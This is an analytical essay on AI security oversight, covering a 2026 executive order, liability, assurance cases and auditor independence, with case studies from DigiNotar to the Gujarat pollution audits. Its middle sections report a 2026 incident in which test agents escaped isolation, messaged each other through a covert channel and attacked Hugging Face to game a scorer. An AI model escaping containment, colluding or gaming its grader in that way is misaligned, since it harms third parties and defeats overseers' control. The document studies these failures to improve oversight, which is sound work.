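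In its strategy, the administration accepts that companies should not have to fend off foreign militaries and intelligence services by themselves. It also promises to "address liability", but doesn't explain whether that means protecting companies from lawsuits or making them easier to sue. The difference matters a great deal if lawsuits are supposed to replace rules.

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has said the administration wants to look at rules on reporting cyber incidents, according to The Record. One makes public companies disclose serious incidents within four business days, and another will require critical infrastructure operators to report incidents. Cairncross wants both to be practical for industry. But customers and investors can't punish a company for a breach they never hear about, so weakening disclosure would weaken the market pressure that is meant to make rules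 unnecessary.

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is the main document for new AI models. President Trump signed it on 2 June. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of the models' hacking ability. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order makes the government's access subject to cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements, but it sets no standard for how the developer protects its own copy of the weights.

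The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing, but this didn't limit the government's other powers. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to briefly restrict Anthropic's two models, as Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

Critics think these events turned a voluntary review into a licence. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points to OpenAI, which in late June, at the government's request, limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group. Officials approved a broad launch in July. The think tank opposes the administration on many subjects, and OpenAI might have agreed anyway. Still, a company that has just seen a rival lose two products will find it hard to refuse such a request.

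Officials finished the framework for these reviews in August but had not published it by 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). This is strange for an approach that aims to spare companies from burdensome rules. If unclear privacy law discourages investment in monitoring, an unpublished framework backed by an implied threat could discourage investment too.

In late September the leading developers signed a joint commitment at the White House covering internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes that the White House announced no way to enforce it. The administration's AI task force has since reacted to individual incidents. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that its first "action" followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications.

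The commitment had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce plans for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish. None of the deadlines is specifically about protecting model weights from theft. Outsiders will at least be able to see in January which companies hired an auditor, though not how much the auditor may examine.

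### Lawsuits and premiums instead of inspectors

If the government sets no rules, lawsuits have to make developers pay for the harm they do to others. American courts often explain negligence with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A company is negligent if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. For instance, a $10 million storage system that removes a 2% chance of a $1 billion loss saves $20 million on average, so a company that doesn't buy it is negligent. A company that expects courts to reason this way will buy the system without an order from a regulator.

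Insurance turns the distant threat of a lawsuit into a yearly premium. An insurer can inspect a developer's security and, if it is weak, charge more or refuse coverage. After heavy losses from ransomware around 2020, many insurers began requiring multifactor authentication before selling a policy, and they made that change faster than most legislatures could have.

The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984 when liability is likely to work better than regulation. It works well when companies understand their risks better than officials do, which is probably true of AI developers, but badly when a company couldn't pay for the harm it caused or would probably escape a lawsuit. Insurers need data on enough past losses to estimate a price, and some confidence that their customers won't all suffer a loss at once.

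The Hugging Face attack meets several of these conditions. OpenAI has said that its models were responsible, it has plenty of money, and the victim can add up its repair costs. Duball reports that plaintiffs in a California class action accuse OpenAI of breaking the state's computer fraud law and argue that the models' autonomy is no defence. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus about "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Developers therefore already have to consider the cost of lawsuits, although an insurer would struggle to price a risk that Anthropic itself calls unpredictable.

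### When a state steals the weights

Suppose a foreign intelligence service bribes an engineer in 2027, copies a model's weights and leaves no trace. Three years later, hackers working for that state use the model to shut down an American hospital's computers. To win damages from the developer, the hospital would have to show that the hackers used this model, that their copy came from the developer, that reasonable security would have stopped the theft, and that the hackers could not have done the same damage with an openly published model. Even if the hospital had an independent 50% chance of proving each point, it would win only about 6% of the time, and the best evidence might be classified.

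Courts can hold a company responsible for a stranger's crime if the crime was foreseeable, but they are often reluctant to. The time limit for suing may also have passed. Some time limits start only when the victim discovers the harm, which helps the hospital only if it learns about the theft.

Most victims might go unpaid even if they could prove their case. If a company worth $200 billion causes $2 trillion of harm, bankruptcy limits what it can lose to about a tenth of the damage. Its shareholders can lose only their investment, so the risk of even greater harm gives them no more reason to pay for security.

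Insurers would find the risk of theft very hard to price. As of December 2025, no theft of frontier weights had been publicly confirmed, so insurers had no record from which to estimate a rate. A state might also use one flaw in widely used software to steal from several insured developers in the same month. Since 2023 the Lloyd's of London insurance market has required standalone cyber policies to exclude at least those state-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function or defend itself. Disputes over such exclusions can last for years. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion after the NotPetya attack of 2017, which Western governments blamed on Russia. Its insurers argued that their exclusion for acts of war applied, and the last of them settled only in 2024.

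Legislators could strengthen liability. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. This might work well for an incident like the Hugging Face attack, where everyone knows what happened, but if a theft stays secret, nobody will sue and no court can award the damages. A fixed penalty for any theft that resulted from poor security would mean victims didn't have to trace the harm. But it would give developers a reason not to look for thefts, unless someone else had the right to inspect their records.

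Compulsory insurance has a precedent in nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund, and the law caps their total liability. But Congress didn't rely on insurers to keep reactors safe. Operators also need a licence, and government inspectors work at the plants.

The government can help prevent theft by states without regulating developers, for example by warning them about planned attacks. June's executive order takes a step in this direction by creating a voluntary clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. But a developer that receives a warning can still decide not to pay for the repair.

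## Which approach exposes hidden assumptions

A government can warn a developer only about weaknesses that somebody has found. Hidden assumptions are among the hardest to find because nobody has written them down. Technology mandates and audits give people different chances to notice them.

A mandate turns the assumptions behind it into law. A rule that two people must approve every copy of a model's weights assumes that the second person will refuse a bad request. A security engineer who comments on an agency's draft can object that a junior employee will approve whatever the boss asks for. But people learn most about a rule after it takes effect, when the comment period is over and companies have already paid to comply. The agency must then repeat the whole procedure to correct the mistake.

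An auditor can raise the objection at any time, and can learn from interviews that one manager at a company supervises both approvers. No public comment would reveal that. However, auditors work from other people's assumptions. Whoever sets the scope has already decided where the danger lies, so an auditor hired to examine storage servers may never meet the approvers. If the standard requires only that the log show two approvals, the company passes. The company also supplies most of the evidence, and an auditor who reads a log is trusting the people who keep it. An audit report can list the facts its conclusions depend on, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, but only those the auditor has thought of.

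### Changing passwords every three months

In 1985 the US Defense Department published a formula for deciding how long a password should last. If a password lasts *L* days, an attacker can make *R* guesses a day, and there are *S* possible passwords, the chance of a correct guess before the password expires is about *LR*/*S*. Halving the password's life halves the risk. The formula works when a computer picks every password at random, as the department recommended, but most organisations let people choose their own.

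NIST's guidance of the early 2000s encouraged many more organisations to demand complicated passwords and regular password changes. Its author, Bill Burr, had little data on the passwords people choose and relied heavily on a paper from the 1980s. The guidance was only advice for private companies, but many employers made regular changes compulsory, as did the security standard for businesses that handle payment cards.

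The hidden assumption behind mandatory password changes was that a thief who had stolen the old password would have to start again. Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter tested this in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010), using more than 7,700 old accounts at the University of North Carolina whose owners had to choose a new password every three months. The researchers cracked earlier passwords and wrote a program that tried the small alterations people often make, such as changing a 1 to a 2. When the program could check its guesses against a stolen password file, it found about 41% of the new passwords within three seconds each. At an ordinary login page, five guesses would have been enough to get into about 17% of the accounts.

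Any large employer could have run this test on its own expired passwords, and NIST could have asked one to do so. Even after the study, NIST took seven years to advise against routine changes. Burr told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2017, "Much of what I did I now regret." NIST's 2025 guidelines go further and prohibit organisations from requiring a change without evidence that someone has compromised the password. In the meantime, an auditor using the old checklist would have marked down a company that had read the research and stopped forcing changes.

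### Wiretap access in telephone networks

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires American telephone companies to build their networks so that the authorities can listen to a suspect's calls with a court order. It assumes that nobody else will be able to use this access. Congress stated this condition in the Act by obliging companies to ensure that an interception starts only with legal authority and the involvement of an employee, but stating the condition doesn't test whether it holds.

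There was good evidence that the assumption was weak. In 2004 and 2005 intruders turned on the wiretapping functions in Vodafone's Greek network and listened to about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's. The security researcher Susan Landau has reported that the NSA tested telephone switches built to comply with the American law and found security problems in every one. Telephone companies could have arranged such tests regularly, and the Federal Communications Commission could have demanded the results.

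Most people learned of the problem from a real attack. In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group the US government links to China, had broken into several American phone companies and might have reached the systems they use for court-ordered wiretaps. The next month US agencies confirmed that the intruders had copied some information covered by court-ordered requests. The wiretap mandate meant that every large network contained something especially valuable to spies who got inside, though it probably didn't let the hackers in, since they could use ordinary weaknesses in network equipment.

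Critics had exposed this assumption years earlier, but the law had not changed. In January 2025 the Commission ruled that the 1994 Act already obliged companies to secure their networks against such intrusions. It withdrew the ruling that November under new leadership.

### DigiNotar passes its audits

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites. A browser connecting to Google checks for a digital certificate showing that the site is Google's. In 2011 browsers accepted certificates from about 600 authorities, so an attacker who controlled any one of them could impersonate almost any site.

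*Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, reports that an independent auditor checked DigiNotar every year against a European standard. PricewaterhouseCoopers certified that DigiNotar's "management system for issuance of certificates" complied. A management system can have written procedures and clear responsibilities while the servers are easy to break into. ENISA lists weak administrator passwords, insufficient logging and a lack of antivirus protection at DigiNotar.

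*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructed the attack on DigiNotar for the Dutch government. The intruder reached DigiNotar's outer web servers on 17 June 2011 and its most protected network on 1 July, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar had divided its network into 24 segments and kept its main servers in a highly secured room. But its firewall allowed many exceptions, and the intruder used compromised machines in the outer segments to reach the inner ones.

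The investigators identified 531 false certificates and couldn't rule out more. DigiNotar had generally kept its logs on the same servers that the intruder controlled, and the investigators found signs of tampering. The company had therefore assumed that anyone who broke into a server would leave its logs alone. An auditor could have tested this assumption by asking who could alter the logs.

DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July and hired a security company. *DigiNotar looses their accreditation for qualified certificates* (Frantzen, 2011) describes an assessment dated 27 July that found intruders on two of the certificate servers and seemed to give DigiNotar a clean bill of health. Hoogstraaten and colleagues later found that the intruder had compromised all eight servers.

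The deception ended on 28 August, when someone publicly posted a false certificate for Google. Attackers had been using it for weeks to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, nearly all in Iran. Google's Chrome browser, which had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to vouch for Google's sites, had warned an Iranian user that something was wrong.

The Dutch telecoms regulator ended DigiNotar's accreditation in September, and the company went bankrupt. Frantzen reports that the regulator found DigiNotar in breach of the European standard on quite a few points, so a narrow standard can't fully explain why the audits failed.

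### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in flight, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air duct. BAE Systems had recently written a safety case for the Nimrod, a document meant to show that the aircraft was acceptably safe. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser, and the Ministry of Defence accepted the safety case.

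Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that many of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for about thirty years, so they treated the safety case largely as paperwork.

A long record without a disaster is evidence that an aircraft is safe, but only in the configuration that flew without one. Engineers had altered the Nimrod several times, and had added in-flight refuelling in the 1980s. BAE could have tested the assumption that the aircraft was still safe by examining where fuel could reach the hot duct. QinetiQ and the ministry could have asked why so many hazards remained open. A hot air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in 2004, but only the fatal fire exposed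 how little the safety case had established.

### Building an assurance case

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but shorten them and rename them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for danger instead of reassurance. Assurance cases, which MITRE wants for AI systems, apply the safety-case method to security and other properties.

Suppose a developer wants to test how well an AI agent can hack computers, and has to show that the agent will stay inside a test environment. The developer first states a claim precise enough to be disproved. "The environment is secure" is too vague. A better claim is "During this two-week test, no agent will act on any computer outside the environment, except to download approved software."

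Next, the author breaks the claim into smaller claims and explains why they are enough to support it. In this case, the smaller claims are that the environment blocks other connections, that each agent works alone, and that staff can stop an agent that begins to escape. Each needs evidence, such as network settings, results of test attacks, or a timed drill in which staff respond to an alert.

The author then lists the assumptions, which are the other things that must be true for the evidence to support the claim. For each one, the author states in advance what evidence would disprove it and what event should trigger a review of the case. A colleague who gains nothing from approving the test should try to add to the list, since an author who wants the test to go ahead may stop looking too early.

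| Part of the argument | Assumption | Evidence that would defeat it | Event that should trigger a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment blocks all connections except the one for approved software | The service that supplies the software can withstand an attack by the agent | A tester or an agent makes the service do anything else | A newly found flaw in the service, a change to it, or an unexplained outage |
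| Each agent works alone | Agents share no place where one can leave information for another | One agent's text appears in another agent's records | Staff add a shared service or run many more agents at once |
| Test attacks on the environment failed | The testers were at least as skilled and persistent as the agent | A stronger tester or model gets out | A more capable model, or more time and computing power for each task |
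| Staff will stop an agent that begins to escape | Monitoring covers this test, and somebody acts on the alerts | A staged escape raises no alert, or nobody responds in time | Anyone switches off a monitor or safeguard, or misses an alert |

Writing the assumptions down also shows whether the defences are separate. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of getting through the barrier, and staff have a 10% chance of failing to stop one that does. If these failures are independent, the chance of an uncontrolled escape is 0.5%. If staff turn off the monitoring for the test, that chance rises to 5%, even though the barrier is unchanged.

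An assurance case works only if people respond when evidence defeats one of its assumptions. If an engineer sees such evidence but doesn't know that the case relies on that assumption, the test will continue. Each assumption therefore needs a named person who receives such evidence and has the authority to stop the test.

### What OpenAI had assumed

The table was written with hindsight, because all four of its assumptions failed, at least in part, in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it didn't yet know which model was behind the attack. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) took responsibility and said it had been testing its models' hacking ability in "a highly isolated environment".

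OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. OpenAI had "tested and validated" the environment, which gave the agents no direct internet access. But the agents got out through previously unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied software. They also used the service to exchange messages, although they were supposed to work separately. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that outside investigators counted about 1,200 agents that had used this channel and about 700 that took part in the attack.

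OpenAI had not applied its usual safeguards, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. It also wasn't monitoring the models' written reasoning during these tests, so it relied almost entirely on isolation to contain them. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but it is the company's own, and OpenAI has improved its monitoring since the attack.

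Some agents tried riskier and riskier methods on tasks they couldn't solve, though someone designing the test might reasonably have assumed they would give up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may have had no solution. The 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. A security auditor might never have thought to ask whether the test contained impossible tasks.

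Evidence against the assumptions had been building since May. Late that month, one OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and gaining internet access it wasn't supposed to have. Jackson and Ford (2026) write in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that another team found related activity on 27 June. After the software service failed in early July, staff opened a security incident, rebuilt the service and resumed testing. The people leading the response didn't know how significant the messages were. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, but OpenAI didn't connect its models to the attack until 20 July.

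If OpenAI's assurance case had required tests to stop after any forbidden internet access, OpenAI could have reviewed the tests' isolation in May. This assumes that staff would have followed the rule even though doing so would have delayed important research.

A mandate might not have helped. A rule banning direct internet access from test environments would have changed nothing, because OpenAI's environment already had none. An auditor who read the documents would have found that the company had tested the environment. But an auditor who asked which internal tests were monitored could have found the gap in monitoring in an afternoon, without discovering any software flaws. A rule requiring companies to monitor all internal tests would have closed that gap, if regulators had thought of internal testing as a danger.

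### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. Their investigation shows that outsiders can correct a company's account and still share its limits. In July OpenAI had said that the models were looking for the test's solutions, but the investigators told Forlini that the agents had already found a way to produce the answers. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their answers pass as honest solutions. According to OpenAI, its version of the scorer didn't make the check the agents feared.

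Jackson and Ford criticise the conditions the investigators worked under. Three researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises to study more than a thousand long transcripts, and they had to use one of the models involved in the attack for much of the reading. They couldn't examine the unreleased model that had run 95% of the agents, and OpenAI limited them to a period that left out the first weeks of activity. Jackson and Ford give its start as 26 June, while Forlini gives 7 July.

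Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said their understanding "shifted greatly" during their last visit, when they received a much more complete set of data. If the visit had ended a day earlier, the same competent people might have published a different explanation. That is a strong reason to be careful with any audit based on material the company has selected.

### Test attacks, incident reports and public logs

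Document review is good at finding gaps visible in a company's own records, such as hazards still marked open or a test without monitoring. It is cheap and can't damage a working system, but it can't show whether a barrier would hold.

Exposing an assumption that nobody has listed requires someone to attack the system. In adversarial testing, people or AI models do this with the owner's permission. They can expose such an assumption because they only need to find an attack that works. *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (2025), by Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, bases an argument on such tests. Testers make a model try to steal data from a copy of the setting where the company will use it, and the developer measures how often it succeeds. The argument still depends on assumptions, including that the testers drew out the model's full ability and that the safeguards will work as well in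 real use.

Failed attacks are weaker evidence of security than they may seem. If an agent escapes with probability *p* in each run, the chance of no escape in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 runs without an escape, a developer can therefore be fairly confident only that the probability is below about 1%. At 1%, a test with 1,200 agents would produce about twelve escapes on average. The calculation also assumes that agents don't help one another, but in July they did.

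The limits of a test attack can hide assumptions too. A company may forbid testers to touch a service that its researchers need, but a real intruder or an escaping agent won't respect this limit. Testers may also stop after two weeks. OpenAI has responded by using its models to attack its isolation continuously, which should come closer to the persistence of an agent. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think stronger security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. A successful test of one model therefore provides little evidence about its successor.

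Incident reports reveal things that few test attacks would, such as the warnings that OpenAI's teams saw in May and June but didn't connect. They also show which assumptions fail in practice. But they usually come after some harm, and only if the company notices the incident and reports it. DigiNotar did neither quickly enough, and ENISA thinks immediate reporting would have limited the damage considerably.

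Reports of near misses would come sooner. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to record cases of agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the worst, ideally with independent researchers. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. A report on the forbidden internet access in May would have been useful, even though nobody outside OpenAI had yet suffered harm.

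Public logs let people outside a certificate authority check which certificates it has issued. CircleID's *A Look at the Security Collapse in the HTTPS Market* (2014) relays a warning that certificate authorities "manage to conceal security incidents". By then, Google's engineers had developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public certificate logs that nobody can secretly alter. Website owners can search them for certificates they never requested. In 2015 Google used the logs to catch Symantec, one of the largest authorities, issuing certificates for Google's sites without permission. Symantec first reported 23 improper test certificates. After Google found more in the logs, Symantec acknowledged another 164 for real websites and 2,458 for addresses that nobody had registered. Symantec's regular audits had not revealed these additional certificates.

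Few AI security records are as suitable for publication as website certificates. A certificate is already public, and the website's owner can recognise a false one. A list of everyone who had copied a model's weights would mostly help thieves identify people to bribe. A developer could instead publish a short digital fingerprint of its access log every day. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the entries, but if someone later changed one, an auditor could see that the log no longer matched. This would have prevented an intruder at DigiNotar from rewriting old records undetected. It wouldn't reveal a copy of the weights that was never logged.

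## Whether auditors can be independent and competent

An auditor who notices that someone has altered an access log still has to report it, perhaps to the company paying for the audit. In most audit systems, that company also chose the auditor and can replace them the next year. The Illinois law works this way, and the six companies that promised the White House to hire outside auditors will presumably choose their own.

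An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to soften its report, and can do so without lying. Suppose a test attack ends one step short of stealing the model's weights. The auditor might be able to defend calling this either a "serious weakness" or an "opportunity for improvement". If the harsher phrase brings a one-in-four chance of losing a contract worth $1 million a year, using it costs the auditor an average of $250,000 a year. The people a theft would harm pay the auditor nothing to offset that loss.

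A company can also influence an audit by controlling its scope. Guha and colleagues describe two sellers of AI hiring software. HireVue advertised that its product had passed a civil rights audit, but it appears to have severely limited what the auditors examined, and it required readers of the report to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Pymetrics called its auditor neutral but framed the questions the auditor asked.

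The usual defence of company-paid audits is that auditors depend on their reputation. There are few AI auditors and many people watching them, so one that approved a careless developer could lose all its business. But that risk deters auditors only if somebody is likely to discover that a report was wrong, and a theft of model weights may stay secret for years. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had a reputation to protect and still approved the accounts of Enron, which in 2000 paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Research cited by Guha and colleagues suggests that audits are more accurate when auditors can't sell other services to the same client.

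### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996 the state had required plants that could pollute heavily to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

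The written rules for auditors were strict. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a false report could end an auditor's career. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, and a proper one at a textile factory would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

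The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover honest work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
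- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants continued to hire and pay their own auditors. Late in the second year the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare the auditors' figures with independent ones.

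The old system was largely corrupt. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

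The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some dishonesty remained, since 39% of the auditors' particle readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came at least partly from changing the auditors' incentives rather than from attracting more honest firms.

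Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Part of this difference came from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11, though they had reason to think the extreme readings were genuine.

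Honest audits hardly changed the share of readings within the legal limits, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution. The audits mainly changed the behaviour of plants that expected serious punishment. When its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for plants less than 50% over the limit.

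Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the results might weaken over time, for instance if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

Guha and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that auditors are more truthful when the company doesn't pay them. This claim is slightly too strong, because the researchers introduced central payment together with the other changes and couldn't measure its effect separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests they helped, though the researchers hadn't randomised the timing. The changes probably depend on one another. A flat fee doesn't stop plants from looking for a lenient auditor if they can still choose their own, and an assigned auditor can keep the higher fee and invent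 the readings if nobody repeats the measurements.

### What would carry over to AI

Assigning auditors and paying them centrally would be fairly easy for AI. California's AB 1 already proposes that the state assign evaluators to developers. A minimum fee would also help, because an audit that costs less than the work it requires probably wasn't done properly.

The surprise checks would be much harder to copy in AI security, because a disagreement between two security teams doesn't show that either was dishonest. Engineers with similar instruments should get similar pollution readings ten days apart, but two competent security teams may attack the same network and get different results because one had a lucky idea or the company changed its systems in between.

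A second team can check some of the findings in a security audit. It can count the people with access to the weights, examine the same sample of log entries, or try again to copy the weights with only one approval. A regulator could also plant a fault, for example by creating an unauthorised administrator's account with the agreement of one or two executives, and see whether the auditor reports it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical version of this test, in which the person paying for an inspection secretly changes something to see if the inspector notices.

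Two teams can also help estimate how many weaknesses both have missed. Suppose one finds 12 weaknesses and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second team found half of the first team's weaknesses, so it probably found about half of all that exist, which makes the total about 20. Together the teams have found 16, so they have missed about 4. This method assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find, so the estimate will usually leave out some of the obscure ones that a foreign intelligence service might use.

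Auditors' accuracy would also be harder to measure in AI because there are few frontier developers. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and more than thirty audit firms, so the researchers could judge each firm on many readings. An AI auditor with one or two clients a year might get a good or bad accuracy score by luck, which makes bonuses for accuracy hard to justify. Random assignment also achieves less if only three firms can do the work. Every repeat check gives more outsiders a close look at the developer's defences.

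The checks also need to carry a penalty. If an auditor gains $250,000 from a lenient report and has a one-in-five chance of getting caught, the penalty must exceed $1.25 million to make leniency unprofitable on average. Losing the right to audit any frontier developer would probably deter a specialist firm, but a large accounting firm could do without the business.

### Inspecting the auditors of company accounts

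American financial regulation lets public companies choose and pay their auditors, but the auditors must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), follow its auditing standards and let it inspect their work. The PCAOB is the model for the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI.

There is reasonable evidence that these inspections help. Guha and colleagues cite studies linking them to better audits in the United States and abroad. One, by the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux, compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whom the board could not inspect because their countries refused to let its inspectors in. The auditors it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weak internal controls. This is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, because countries that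 admit American inspectors may differ in other ways from those that don't.

Guha and colleagues report that the board expected to find deficiencies in about 40% of the audits it inspected in 2022. A deficiency generally means that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, though the accounts may still have been correct. The board deliberately inspects many of the riskier audits, so the rate for all audits may be lower. Even so, it expected this many deficiencies after nearly twenty years of inspecting firms, in a profession with detailed standards and long training. AI auditing has neither, so its first inspections could easily find more deficiencies.

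Auditors can cheat on inspections too. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that their oversight board planned to inspect, partly by hiring people from the board. They reviewed and improved the paperwork for those audits. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the case. An AI oversight board would recruit from the few firms it inspected, so it would need to keep its inspection plans secret even from most of its staff.

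Inspection doesn't quickly stop an auditor who lies. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled charges against the audit firm BF Borgers. More than 500 company filings contained the firm's false statements that its audits met the PCAOB's standards. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and its owner $2 million, and both accepted a permanent ban from practising before the SEC. An auditor can easily claim that an audit met the standards when it didn't, so readers of an AI audit need some assurance that somebody has checked the work behind it.

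Security certificates may have the same weakness. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) describes anonymous accusations against Delve, which uses AI to automate compliance work. The start-up investor Y Combinator had backed Delve but quietly dropped it. Because the accusations are anonymous, the BF Borgers settlement is much better evidence of what can go wrong.

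### Honest auditors who miss things

The auditors in Gujarat knew how to take a water sample, but an AI auditor could be honest and still not know where to look. That may be why a security company found intruders on only two of DigiNotar's eight compromised servers.

Guha and colleagues think the main technical obstacle to AI audits is the lack of agreed criteria. New York City required employers to get yearly bias audits of AI hiring tools, but twice postponed enforcement while people asked what exactly the auditors should measure. A vague criterion, such as "no discrimination", leaves each auditor to interpret it, while a narrow one, such as a single measure of fairness, can miss most of the problem.

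Security should be easier to audit than fairness, because people disagree about what makes a hiring system fair but agree that a developer's weights shouldn't be stolen. Auditors can also borrow from established cybersecurity standards. Defences that only frontier developers need, such as those against attacks by a state or by the developer's own models, are harder to audit.

Auditors can also disagree even when the criteria are clear. Guha and colleagues cite a study in which food safety inspectors who saw identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time about whether to record a major violation. In a randomised trial, training and review by colleagues made inspectors more accurate and consistent. Pairs of AI auditors could likewise assess the same developer separately and compare their findings before reporting.

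A precise standard also makes it easier for auditors to be independent. If the rule says that no more than fifty people may have access to the weights, an auditor who finds sixty can point to the rule when the client complains. A personal opinion that sixty is too many would be harder to defend. This may be why detailed rules for financial audits in Belgium both reduced errors and made auditors more independent, as Guha and colleagues report.

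But agreeing on standards takes time. American agencies began researching automatic fingerprint matching in 1967, and the first standard that Guha and colleagues mention came out in 1986. The compulsory audits in Illinois begin in 2028, well before standards written at the usual speed would be ready. Large developers are also likely to be over-represented on any committee that writes AI standards, because sending one engineer to the meetings can cost a company more than $300,000 a year.

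Security experts also see a need for better procedures. For *AI Security Priorities*, more than twenty leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked tasks in AI security. Protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies came seventh for importance, and specifications for top-level test attacks came second for cost-effectiveness. These tasks would probably have ranked lower if auditors already had a procedure that most experts trusted.

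Three of the paper's authors have a financial interest in that conclusion. They work for Irregular, a company that sells test attacks, security assessments and audits to AI developers and governments, and two of them are co-founders who own shares in it. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. The paper discloses all this and says that its recommendations could expand the company's market. RAND asked independent reviewers to look for signs of bias in the method and the recommendations. The need for procedures is still believable, because Guha and colleagues, working at a law school, reached a similar view, but the exact ranking deserves less trust.

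The disclosure also shows how small the field is. Most people who know how to attack an AI developer's systems learned by working for AI developers or selling services to them. Barring everyone with such ties would rule out many of the people with the necessary skills. A more practical rule would bar a firm from auditing any developer that had bought other services from it in the previous two or three years.

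### Dividing the work between public and private auditors

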